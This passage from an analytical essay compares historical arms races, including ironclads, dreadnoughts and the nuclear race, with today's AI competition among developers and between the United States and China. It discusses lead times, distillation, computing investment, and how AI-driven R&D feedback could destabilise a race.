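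### Which races settled, and in what sense

| Race | Main innovation | Ratio of strength | Was the dispute settled? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France, 1840–66 | Steam battleships and ironclads | Near parity, then back to about 3:2 | Not formally | Levelled off |
| France and Prussia, 1866–70 | Breech-loading rifles and artillery | Prussia ahead overall | No | War |
| Germany against France and Russia, 1887–93 | Smokeless-powder rifles | Germany kept a secure position | Only partly | Levelled off at a higher level |
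| Argentina and Chile, 1890–1902 | Modern warships bought in Europe | Roughly equal | Yes | Treaty |
| Britain and Germany, 1898–1912 | Dreadnoughts | Germany rose to 64 per cent, then fell back | No | Slackened, but war in 1914 |
| European armies, 1910–14 | Little that was new | Germany's lead was shrinking | No | War |
| Britain, the United States and Japan, 1916–30 | Larger capital ships, then cruisers | Fixed by treaty | Yes, until Japan's politics changed | Treaties |
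| Germany against Britain and France, 1934–39 | Monoplanes and tanks | Germany's lead was shrinking | No | War |
| Japan and the United States, 1934–41 | Mainly a race in numbers | Japan's regional lead was about to end | No | War |

The Anglo-French naval race and the European land race of 1887–93 levelled off without the disputes behind them being settled. The two races that ended in treaties came with political settlements, while none of the races that ended in war did. This supports a modest version of the status quo thesis, that a settlement makes peace more likely but races can slow without one.

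Crisis stability and preventive motives followed a different pattern. In the Dreadnought years, Britain had the better opportunity for a surprise attack, but it was confident of staying ahead and did not attack. In 1870, 1914, 1939 and 1941, leaders on at least one side had reason to think that waiting would worsen their position. The elder Moltke thought so in 1887, but Bismarck would not start a war for that reason.

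Some races in new weapons settled and others ended in war, so innovation alone does not distinguish the two groups. Naval races levelled off more often than land races, partly because Britain, which led three of the naval races, was fairly content with its position and could usually afford to defend it. Another reason comes from Huntington, who wrote that governments found armies harder to limit than navies because continental states believed that their survival depended directly on their armies and that they might have to use them at a moment's notice.

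## Did the nuclear arms race settle?

The nuclear arms race partly settled. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually stopped adding missile launchers and later dismantled most of their warheads, but they never stopped making their weapons more accurate or looking for ways to find the other side's. They also never went to war with each other. Neither side could expect to gain from an all-out war, partly because both had forces that could survive an attack. The end of the Berlin crises in the early 1960s probably owed more to a political settlement than to these forces.

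### How quickly the follower caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Espionage helped it catch up, as the bomb closely copied an American design that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow. Huntington records that a small but articulate group of Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the American monopoly ended. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that American officials in the early 1950s still feared that their nuclear lead was temporary, and some asked whether to force a showdown before it disappeared.

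Huntington's best example of rapid catching up was the hydrogen bomb, but his figure of ten months for the Soviet lag is misleading because the two countries' first bombs were very different. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested what it called a hydrogen bomb a little over nine months later, on 12 August 1953. The American device had two stages, in which a fission explosion compressed and ignited separate fusion fuel, and it released about 10 megatons (the energy of 10 million tons of TNT). The Soviet bomb had layers of fusion fuel around a fission core and released about 0.4 megatons, less than a pure fission bomb the United States had also tested in November 1952.

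David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), treats the 1953 Soviet bomb and the two-stage bomb as distinct steps. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans. The 1953 bomb was ahead of the first American two-stage device in one respect, because an aircraft could carry it, while the American device was the size of a small building. In March 1954 the United States tested a two-stage design small enough to become a usable bomb. Measured from that test, the Soviet lag was about 21 months.

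The length of the lag matters for judging President Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb, which he announced in January 1950 against the advice of a scientific committee chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Huntington compared the choice to Britain's over the Dreadnought, since in each case the leading country had to decide whether to make its own weapons obsolete before a rival did. Huntington thought the Soviet test proved Truman right. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, because it could have started after a Soviet test and relied on its fission bombs to deter an attack in the meantime.

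Soviet physicists had been working on the layered design since 1948, so American restraint alone would probably not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb. But York's argument requires only that the Soviet programme was slow enough, and the three-year lag supports this better than the nine-month one.

With missiles, the follower could appear to be ahead. Huntington described the two powers as neck and neck in 1957, and the Soviet Union was the first to test an intercontinental missile. Many Americans then feared a "missile gap". But in September 1961 American intelligence, using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles.

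| Innovation | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb test | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile test | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | About 1 year |
| Submarines with 16 long-range missiles | United States, 1960 | Soviet Union, 1967 | 7 years |
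| Missiles with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |

The average lag in these five cases is about four years. Jennings counted the revolutionary changes in long-range nuclear forces and found one every 4.7 years on average, so the follower often caught up shortly before the next change began. The superpowers were therefore unequal in their newest weapons for much of the Cold War. This counts against Huntington's claim that new weapons keep rivals roughly equal.

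### Enough weapons to retaliate

A secure second strike could stabilise a race between unequal rivals because, past a certain point, more or better weapons add little to a state's ability to deter. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had analysed nuclear forces for the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads reaching Soviet targets would kill about 37 million people and destroy 59 per cent of Soviet industry. With 400 warheads, the figures rose to 74 million and 76 per cent. Doubling the number to 800 would kill another 22 million people but destroy only one more percentage point of industry, because the attacker would be running out of large targets.

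A country's ability to retaliate depends on how many of its warheads would reach their targets after an enemy attack. Suppose a country has 2,000 warheads, half would survive a first strike, and 80 per cent of the survivors would get through. It could deliver 800, so it could give up half its force and still deliver 400. Now suppose its rival builds more accurate missiles and better defences, so that only 10 per cent survive and only half of those get through. The same 2,000 warheads would deliver 100, and the country would need 8,000 to deliver 400. Saturation can therefore stop a race only while most of the weapons can survive and reach their targets.

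The saturation point also depends on how much damage is enough to deter. McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that political leaders would see a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder. If he was right, saturation comes far below 400 warheads. China acted for decades as though a small force was enough. It tested its first bomb in 1964, but American estimates still put its stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

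American behaviour in the 1960s also fits the idea of saturation. The first submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960. By Jennings's figures, yearly American spending on strategic nuclear forces peaked at about $11 billion in the 1962 fiscal year and was $7–8 billion from 1965 to 1973. The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967 and did not resume when the Soviet Union overtook it in the total number of missiles and long-range bombers in 1970. In Richardson's terms, its reaction to Soviet launchers had become very weak. However, the Vietnam War may have limited the money available, and the United States was about to put many more warheads on its existing launchers.

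### Was it Berlin or the submarines?

In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), Trachtenberg explains the end of the most dangerous years differently. In his account, the central dispute of the early Cold War was over how much power West Germany should have. Soviet leaders were especially worried that it would acquire its own nuclear weapons. They pressured West Berlin, a Western enclave inside East Germany, partly to make the United States restrain West Germany.

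By 1963 the two sides had reached an understanding that West Germany would have no nuclear weapons of its own, American troops would stay to protect it, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. That year's test ban treaty, which West Germany also signed, was part of the arrangement, but no single treaty contained these terms.

The timing supports Trachtenberg's explanation. The worst crises ran from the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The United States had missiles hidden at sea from 1960, but the Soviet Union had no comparable submarines until about 1967, and in 1962 its few intercontinental missiles were vulnerable to attack. If the crises had ended because both sides had a secure second strike, we would expect calm in the second half of the 1960s, but it came to Europe in 1963.

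But a nuclear force can deter before it is secure against a first strike. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American leaders could not be sure of destroying every Soviet weapon that could reach the United States, and the few that survived might have destroyed several cities. The fear both governments felt during the crisis may also have made them more careful. The crisis, the Soviet submarines and the settlement all came within about five years of each other, so the dates from this one rivalry can't show how much the crisis and the submarines each contributed to the settlement.

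Opinion polls provide limited evidence on whether the arms race settled. Jennings reports that in 1960 more than half of Americans thought a peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union was impossible, compared with between 11 and 38 per cent in 1970–72. But the figure jumped from 37 to 50 per cent in the summer of 1968, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and was still 45 per cent in October. Public fear seems to have followed political events more closely than changes in weapons, although the polls do not show what leaders thought.

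Later events distinguish somewhat better between the two explanations. In the early 1980s, relations were poor and nuclear competition had intensified, with both sides deploying new nuclear missiles in Europe, yet the settlement held and there was no third Berlin crisis.

India and Pakistan are closer to the opposite case because they have nuclear weapons but no agreement on who should own Kashmir. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) findings reported in Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan*. Nuclear weapons may have kept the fighting limited, but they did not prevent it. The comparison is imperfect because both arsenals are much smaller than the superpowers'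 were.

### More warheads on the same missiles

In May 1972 the superpowers signed two agreements, known together as SALT I. One froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to two small sites for shooting down missiles, later reduced to one.

The ABM Treaty helped preserve saturation by allowing surviving missiles to reach their targets. It also removed a reason to build more missiles. In an example from Hoag, one missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying an undefended city. A defence that stops 30 per cent of incoming missiles reduces this to 56 per cent, but firing a second missile raises it to 81 per cent. An attacker can therefore cancel out the defence by doubling the number of missiles aimed at the city.

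SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States had already begun to deploy missiles whose warheads could hit separate targets. According to a 1970 estimate cited by Jennings, the programmes then planned would give the United States 10,264 separately targetable strategic weapons and the Soviet Union 6,295. The number of warheads kept growing after the number of launchers levelled off, and by 1990 each side had roughly 10,000.

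SALT I was roughly the kind of treaty Huntington had recommended, but it did not stop either side from putting several warheads on one missile, which made a first strike more tempting. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 of its largest missiles, the SS-18, which could carry ten warheads each, or 3,080 in total. The United States had 1,054 missile silos, so aiming two warheads at each would have required 2,108. America's land-based missiles had become a target, although it could still have retaliated from its submarines, which remained safe.

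The editors who reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987 thought that Britain's nineteenth-century navy would have avoided this mistake. Its rule was never to introduce a weapon that made its own fleet obsolete, but to respond quickly if a rival did. A government following that rule would have expected the Soviet Union to copy multiple warheads and would not have deployed them first. But if the Soviet Union was going to develop them anyway, waiting would have given it the lead. The Americans had faced much the same choice over the hydrogen bomb, but this time a treaty was already under negotiation.

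Governments also kept trying to undermine each other's second strike. Austin Long and Brendan Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), collected evidence that the American navy could often find and follow Soviet missile submarines, and that intelligence agencies put great effort into tracking mobile missiles on land. Their later article, *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017; MAD stands for mutual assured destruction), argues that Soviet leaders doubted whether their own forces could retaliate effectively. If so, weapons that outside analysts considered secure did not reassure Soviet leaders.

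In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that one American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance by 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, firing two at each of 100 silos would have left about 83 intact in 1985 and about four in 2017, so a purely qualitative improvement had removed most of the protection that silos once gave.

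These calculations leave out a great deal, including the attacker's need to know where every missile is and the possibility that the victim fires before the warheads land. Even four surviving missiles could destroy several cities, which by Bundy's standard is more than enough to deter. The evidence that governments kept competing is therefore stronger than the evidence that any of them could have won. Governments may have kept competing partly for domestic reasons, such as pressure from the armed services for new missiles. Better sensors could still change the balance, and Fearon has considered whether AI might eventually end mutual vulnerability.

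### After New START

The American stockpile fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in September 2023. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces was New START, signed in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), each side could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume.

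New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Russia offered to keep its main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Matt Korda of SIPRI believes a new nuclear arms race is already under way, with every nuclear state adding weapons, improving them or both. Korda points out in Watson's *«Jeder Nuklearstaat baut sein Atomwaffenarsenal aus»* that the United States and Russia could now load many hundreds of extra warheads onto their existing missiles and bombers.

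SIPRI's figures do not yet show a large build-up by the United States or Russia. SIPRI estimated that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, 54 fewer than a year earlier, and that the American and Russian military stockpiles had stayed roughly stable, as Mail.ru's *В SIPRI спрогнозировали рост ядерных арсеналов в мире* reports. The count was made a month before the treaty expired, so it doesn't cover what either government has done since the limits ended. SIPRI expects both stockpiles to grow.

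The growth of China's arsenal is clearer. The Pentagon estimates that its stockpile of warheads grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. SIPRI put it at 620 in January 2026, up only about 20 in a year. China would need to add roughly 75 to 95 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. According to *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion* (Mahmud, 2026), it has also loaded hundreds of missiles into new silo fields. In July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile at its full range of more than 7,200 kilometres for the first time (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*).

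China says that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and never takes part in arms races. Its expansion could be consistent with the first claim. If only 10 per cent of its warheads would survive an attack and half of those would reach their targets, 200 warheads would deliver ten and 1,000 would deliver 50. A government that wanted only to deter might therefore expand its arsenal as American missiles became more accurate, but it should stop once it is confident that it could retaliate. If China keeps building long after that, a desire for parity or prestige would be a better explanation.

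American missile defence makes that stopping point harder to identify. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and President Trump now plans a much larger system, Golden Dome. It could cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Nuklearwaffenbestände nehmen laut SIPRI-Bericht weltweit zu*. Even if the system turns out to work poorly, Russia and China may prepare in case it works well. China's growth also creates the three-sided problem that Richardson's equations describe, because an American force large enough to deter both rivals may look threatening to each of them.

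Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that nuclear war must never be fought. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. This refusal fits Huntington's observation that the stronger side in a race usually asks the weaker one to accept the existing ratio as permanent.

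### Levelling off and avoiding war

The nuclear arms race reached race stability in launchers in the 1970s and in warheads in the late 1980s, but never in accuracy or tracking. Saturation probably explains why the United States let the Soviet Union overtake it in launchers, but not the large cuts, which came about 20 years after both sides had secure forces, when the Cold War was ending. A political settlement may also have helped earlier. Jennings notes that the United States accepted rough nuclear parity at the same time as East-West agreements implicitly confirmed Europe's post-war borders.

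The absence of war needs a separate explanation. The settlement of 1963 removed the dispute most likely to start a war, and the prospect of retaliation meant that neither side could expect to gain from one, even when they were far from equal. War was still possible. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year from 1945 to 1989, the chance of avoiding one for all 44 years would have been about 64 per cent; at 2 per cent a year, it would have been about 41 per cent. The race may therefore have been much more dangerous than it now looks.

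## Is the competition among AI developers a qualitative arms race?

The competition among AI developers is partly a qualitative arms race. Developers compete on the quality of their models, which they replace far faster than navies replaced battleships, and followers usually catch up within months. But developers also compete on the quantity of their computing power, which a new model does not make obsolete, and their spending on it is rising steeply. The competition between the United States and China is closer to an arms race than the competition between companies, because only states have armed forces to use against each other. Even so, much of what both countries' companies build is civilian.

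### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

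The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes Epoch's data as showing the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch counts changes in the leading model, not the leading company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's own o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six consecutive months. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI led again from April to November 2025, replacing its own best model three times.

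Epoch also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. In its mid-2026 figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but each score's margin of error spans more than ten points. The leading American companies are therefore close to equal, but they overtake each other less often than the seven-week figure suggests.

### How far behind the followers are

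Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the best American models are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Epoch has published estimates, The Decoder reports an American government test, and NDTV reports a British one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives Epoch's figure for a more recent pair of models.

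| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023–25 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | US government | 8 months |
| Chinese open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |
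| GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The lowest figure, four months, is probably too low. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, where the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap is roughly seven months of progress. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot prepare for, and that American companies do not always release their best models.

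Some reports instead give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. But in November the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index, run by the company Artificial Analysis, which was 28 per cent below the best American model's score of 65.

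The Stanford figure comes from a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports 1,503 points for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any model. A 39-point lead means people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

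The lag in months is easier to interpret, and it has changed much less than the headlines suggest. US government testers think it is growing and British ones found it shrinking, but the latest estimate is close to the 2023–25 average. Ahmed reports that it could reach nine months as the United States tightens restrictions on chips and copying.

### Equality or a steady gap?

The leading American companies fit Huntington's prediction of equality fairly well. China and the United States do not, since Epoch found that every model to lead its index from 2023 to 2025 was American. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, a country seven months behind is about four leading models behind. This steady gap looks more like dynamic equilibrium than equality.

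Followers keep up partly by learning from the leader. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, give several examples. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but rivals now knew the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later.

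Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. This would give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that roughly in half.

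If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount, the estimate implies that increasing the American advantage from 16 to 32 times would lengthen the lead by only about three months, while stopping distillation would add twice as much. The think tank's calculation is rough, but it suggests that the gap is short largely because Chinese developers can easily learn from American models. The states that were behind in Huntington's arms races also relied on leaked information, but they usually had no direct access to the new weapon, whereas American models were queried 16 million times.

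### Would equal models mean equal power?

Two countries with equally capable models could still differ greatly in power. If one had 16 times as much computing power, it could run 16 times as many copies of its model and search 16 times as much software for weaknesses in the same time. An index of capability measures neither this difference nor how well each country's armed forces use their models.

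A general index can also hide gaps in particular skills. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) says that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, nearly matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. But a joint American and British assessment, which Heffernan cites, found Kimi K3 well behind recent American models at cyber operations.

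Even a lead of a few months can matter, because developers can deploy software much faster than shipyards can build a fleet. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and partner organisations were already using it to find and fix them. In June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests that the model caused much of the increase, although Epoch did not establish this. The partners used the lead for defence, but a government could use a similar lead to break into a rival's systems.

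With ironclads, the follower could catch up before the leader had enough ships to exploit its lead. A leading AI developer may be able to exploit its lead before followers catch up, even though they copy AI models much faster than navies copied ironclads.

A lead in AI might still not change the nuclear balance. Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker could not test its plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep them off computer networks. But in the same volume, the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expected its rival to gain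 the ability to carry out such a strike might attack to prevent it.

### Computing power accumulates

According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Much of this is for data centres and their chips, though the totals also include other buildings and equipment. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $764 billion for these four companies and Oracle, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance in China. By some estimates, spending is growing by over 80 per cent a year at the Chinese companies and about 76 per cent at the American ones.

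AI companies' spending has risen, whereas Huntington expected spending in a qualitative race to stay flat. The companies do move staff and chips from old models to new ones, but each generation has also needed more chips than the last.

A new model does not devalue existing chips in the way that the *Dreadnought* devalued older battleships. When o1 appeared, companies could train and run similar models on the chips they already had. The side with more computing power therefore keeps that advantage when a new kind of model restarts the competition. Chips resemble both a shipyard, because developers use them to build new models, and a fleet, because developers need them to run those models. Britain's larger yards repeatedly restored its lead over France and Germany, and computing power may be doing the same for the United States.

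But most of the stock is recent. If spending grew by 77 per cent every year and nothing wore out, the latest two years' purchases would make up about two-thirds of everything bought. A rival that matched the leader's spending for a few years could therefore close most of the gap. China would struggle to do this, mainly because American export controls limit the chips it can buy. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would also struggle to pay for enough chips.

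Chips improve too, so even this part of the race is not purely quantitative. This mixture is normal, since Jennings found no pure example of either kind of race between the superpowers. In AI, though, the two parts constrain each other unusually little. A company can train a better model on the same chips it uses to serve its customers, whereas navies had to choose between more old ships and fewer new ones.

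### The case against calling it an arms race

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI competition was not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose military spending or forces grow unusually fast in response to each other, and AI accounted for less than 1 per cent of the American defence budget by the estimate he used. He compared AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity. He still worried that armed forces would rush unsafe systems into use to avoid falling behind.

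Spending has since grown so much that the four companies' planned investment for 2026 is about as large as the entire American defence budget was when Scharre wrote. But the money is mostly private and pays largely for products sold to businesses and consumers, so his objection still has force. American companies even buy from the supposed enemy. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, and El Financiero describes a San Francisco start-up that cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to one.

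Competition among AI developers could be a qualitative arms race even though most AI has a civilian purpose, because a model that finds flaws in a company's software can also find them in an enemy's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A government that sees a rival's commercial model improve may therefore reasonably count the improvement as a military gain.

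Arbel and Tokson argue more broadly that AI competition has no finish line, that knowledge spreads too easily for a lead to last, and that a company that races ahead often speeds up its competitors too. In their view, a country could win permanently only by conquering or disabling its rival. They accept that self-improving AI might create a lasting lead, but doubt that the gains would compound for long enough.

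These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can win the race, but weaker reasons to deny that it exists. The naval race between Britain and Germany had no finish line either, and Huntington expected equality because new weapons spread rapidly. The features that Arbel and Tokson describe are therefore typical of a qualitative arms race. The two also accept that leads in advanced chipmaking and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because both technologies depend on factories and experience as well as published ideas. The computing power used for AI relies on the same chipmaking.

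American officials talk as if they were in a race. The government titled its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and made "dominance in this global race" its main goal. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of systems because "speed wins". The Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, has warned that falling behind China in AI would mean falling behind it everywhere. Huntington's definition requires each side to set its efforts by the other's, so what officials believe about China is part of the evidence. But their statements do not prove that the race is real, and technology lobbyists have used similar language to oppose regulation.

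The goals in the AI competition are less specific than those in earlier arms races. Germany wanted a fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's, while the United States has not said how large a lead over China would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing drives American policy more than measured capability does. Without a target ratio, a government may never relax, even when the gap moves in its favour.

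### Can talk of a race create one?

Several writers think that calling the competition a race helps make it one. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, noted that AI companies had moved from promising benefits for humanity to warning about China. She argued that these warnings helped the companies win government support and avoid unwanted regulation, but also gave China a reason to believe that falling behind would leave it permanently subordinate. Companies that need power stations and favourable laws therefore have some of the same incentive to stir up hostility that Huntington saw in governments running quantitative races.

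Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race creates a security dilemma between the two countries. This is in tension with their article's title, because even a race that starts from a mistaken belief becomes real once both sides act on it. Their stronger claim is that governments could still stop, since nothing about the technology forces them to race.

There is little evidence that words alone have this effect. None of these writers measures whether Chinese spending rises after American speeches, and companies would compete for customers whatever politicians said. The clearest reactions have been to policies on chips. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry, as Werner reports.

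This pattern supports the University of Chicago thesis *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), which classifies the rivalry mainly as a "latent" arms race over resources such as chips, computing power and talent. The thesis associates latent races with war more closely than it does races in deployable weapons. Latent races might be dangerous because a country cut off from an essential input can expect to grow weaker even while its current forces are intact, as Japan could in 1941 after losing its supply of American oil.

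### Companies are not states

Huntington's conditions apply differently to companies and to states.

| Condition | AI companies | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Two main rivals | No, several compete at once | Yes |
| Forces that can be used against each other | No | Yes, though AI is only part of them |
| Each side responds to the other | Yes, often within months | Partly, most clearly over chips |
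| New types quickly replace old ones | Yes | Yes |
| Rough equality in quality | Yes, among the American leaders | No, a fairly steady American lead |
| Flat total spending | No | No |

Companies have no armies or territory, so a company that falls behind cannot be invaded and cannot start a preventive war. It can poach staff, sue, buy a smaller competitor or specialise in cheaper products. In a Bloomberg Businessweek test, several models built a working website for a fictional coffee shop. Anthropic's Fable 5 did it for $48.99 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max for $4.08. A company can therefore survive with a weaker model if enough customers care about price.

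Falling behind is also less permanent for a company. Google lost its early advantage to OpenAI, but its Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch's index in November 2025. Courts can enforce contracts between companies, which makes the commitment problem less severe than between states. Rivals may even depend on each other. Anthropic, for example, depends on Google and Amazon, which have invested in it and sell it computing power. Crisis stability therefore has no close equivalent among companies, though race stability does.

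Companies, like states, fear falling behind. Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less, so a company that stopped improving its models would soon be selling something that customers could run themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that recent open models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around $1 trillion, which makes this a costly time to lose ground. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that such pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. The main danger of a race between companies is therefore an accident or misuse, rather than an attack by one company on another.

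The competition among companies and the competition between states also reinforce each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supported some form of slowdown, but El Financiero reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems willing to follow. Officials cite China as a reason not to restrain American companies, and each company can cite China and its domestic rivals as reasons not to restrain itself. The states would remain rivals even if the companies reached a settlement, and any settlement between the states would have to bind companies that still wanted to outdo each other.

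## Does AI progress move the line between a stable and an unstable race?

AI progress probably makes a race less stable, mainly because developers can use AI systems to build better ones. Current estimates suggest that this feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, but a race can become unstable well before the feedback becomes self-sustaining. There is also no known level at which more AI capability stops mattering, although nuclear weapons limit what a leading state could do with it. Copying makes a race more stable by shortening leads, at least when followers have enough chips to use what they copy.

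### When capability produces more capability

A battleship could not design the next battleship, and a large stock of missiles did nothing to enlarge itself. Richardson's equations reflect this, since a country's own arms only slow its build-up. To represent a technology that speeds up its own development, we can add a self-reinforcing term, s:

dx/dt = ky − ax + sx + g

dy/dt = lx − by + sy + h

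The new term cancels part of the restraint from cost, so a and b in effect shrink to a − s and b − s. If a = b = 0.5 and k = l = 0.3, as in the earlier example, the race levels off only while s is below 0.2. The table shows what happens when g = h = 1 and both countries start from zero. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not an estimate of R&D feedback in AI or a forecast.

| s | Level after 10 years | Level after 50 years | Final level |
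|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 7.9 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 224 | No limit |

With s at 0.15, the race is still stable but settles at 20 units instead of 5. With s at 0.25, it grows without limit. A country with that same feedback but no rival would settle at 4 units, because its own restraint of 0.5 is larger than s. Feedback too weak to cause unlimited growth in one country alone can therefore make a race between two countries unstable.

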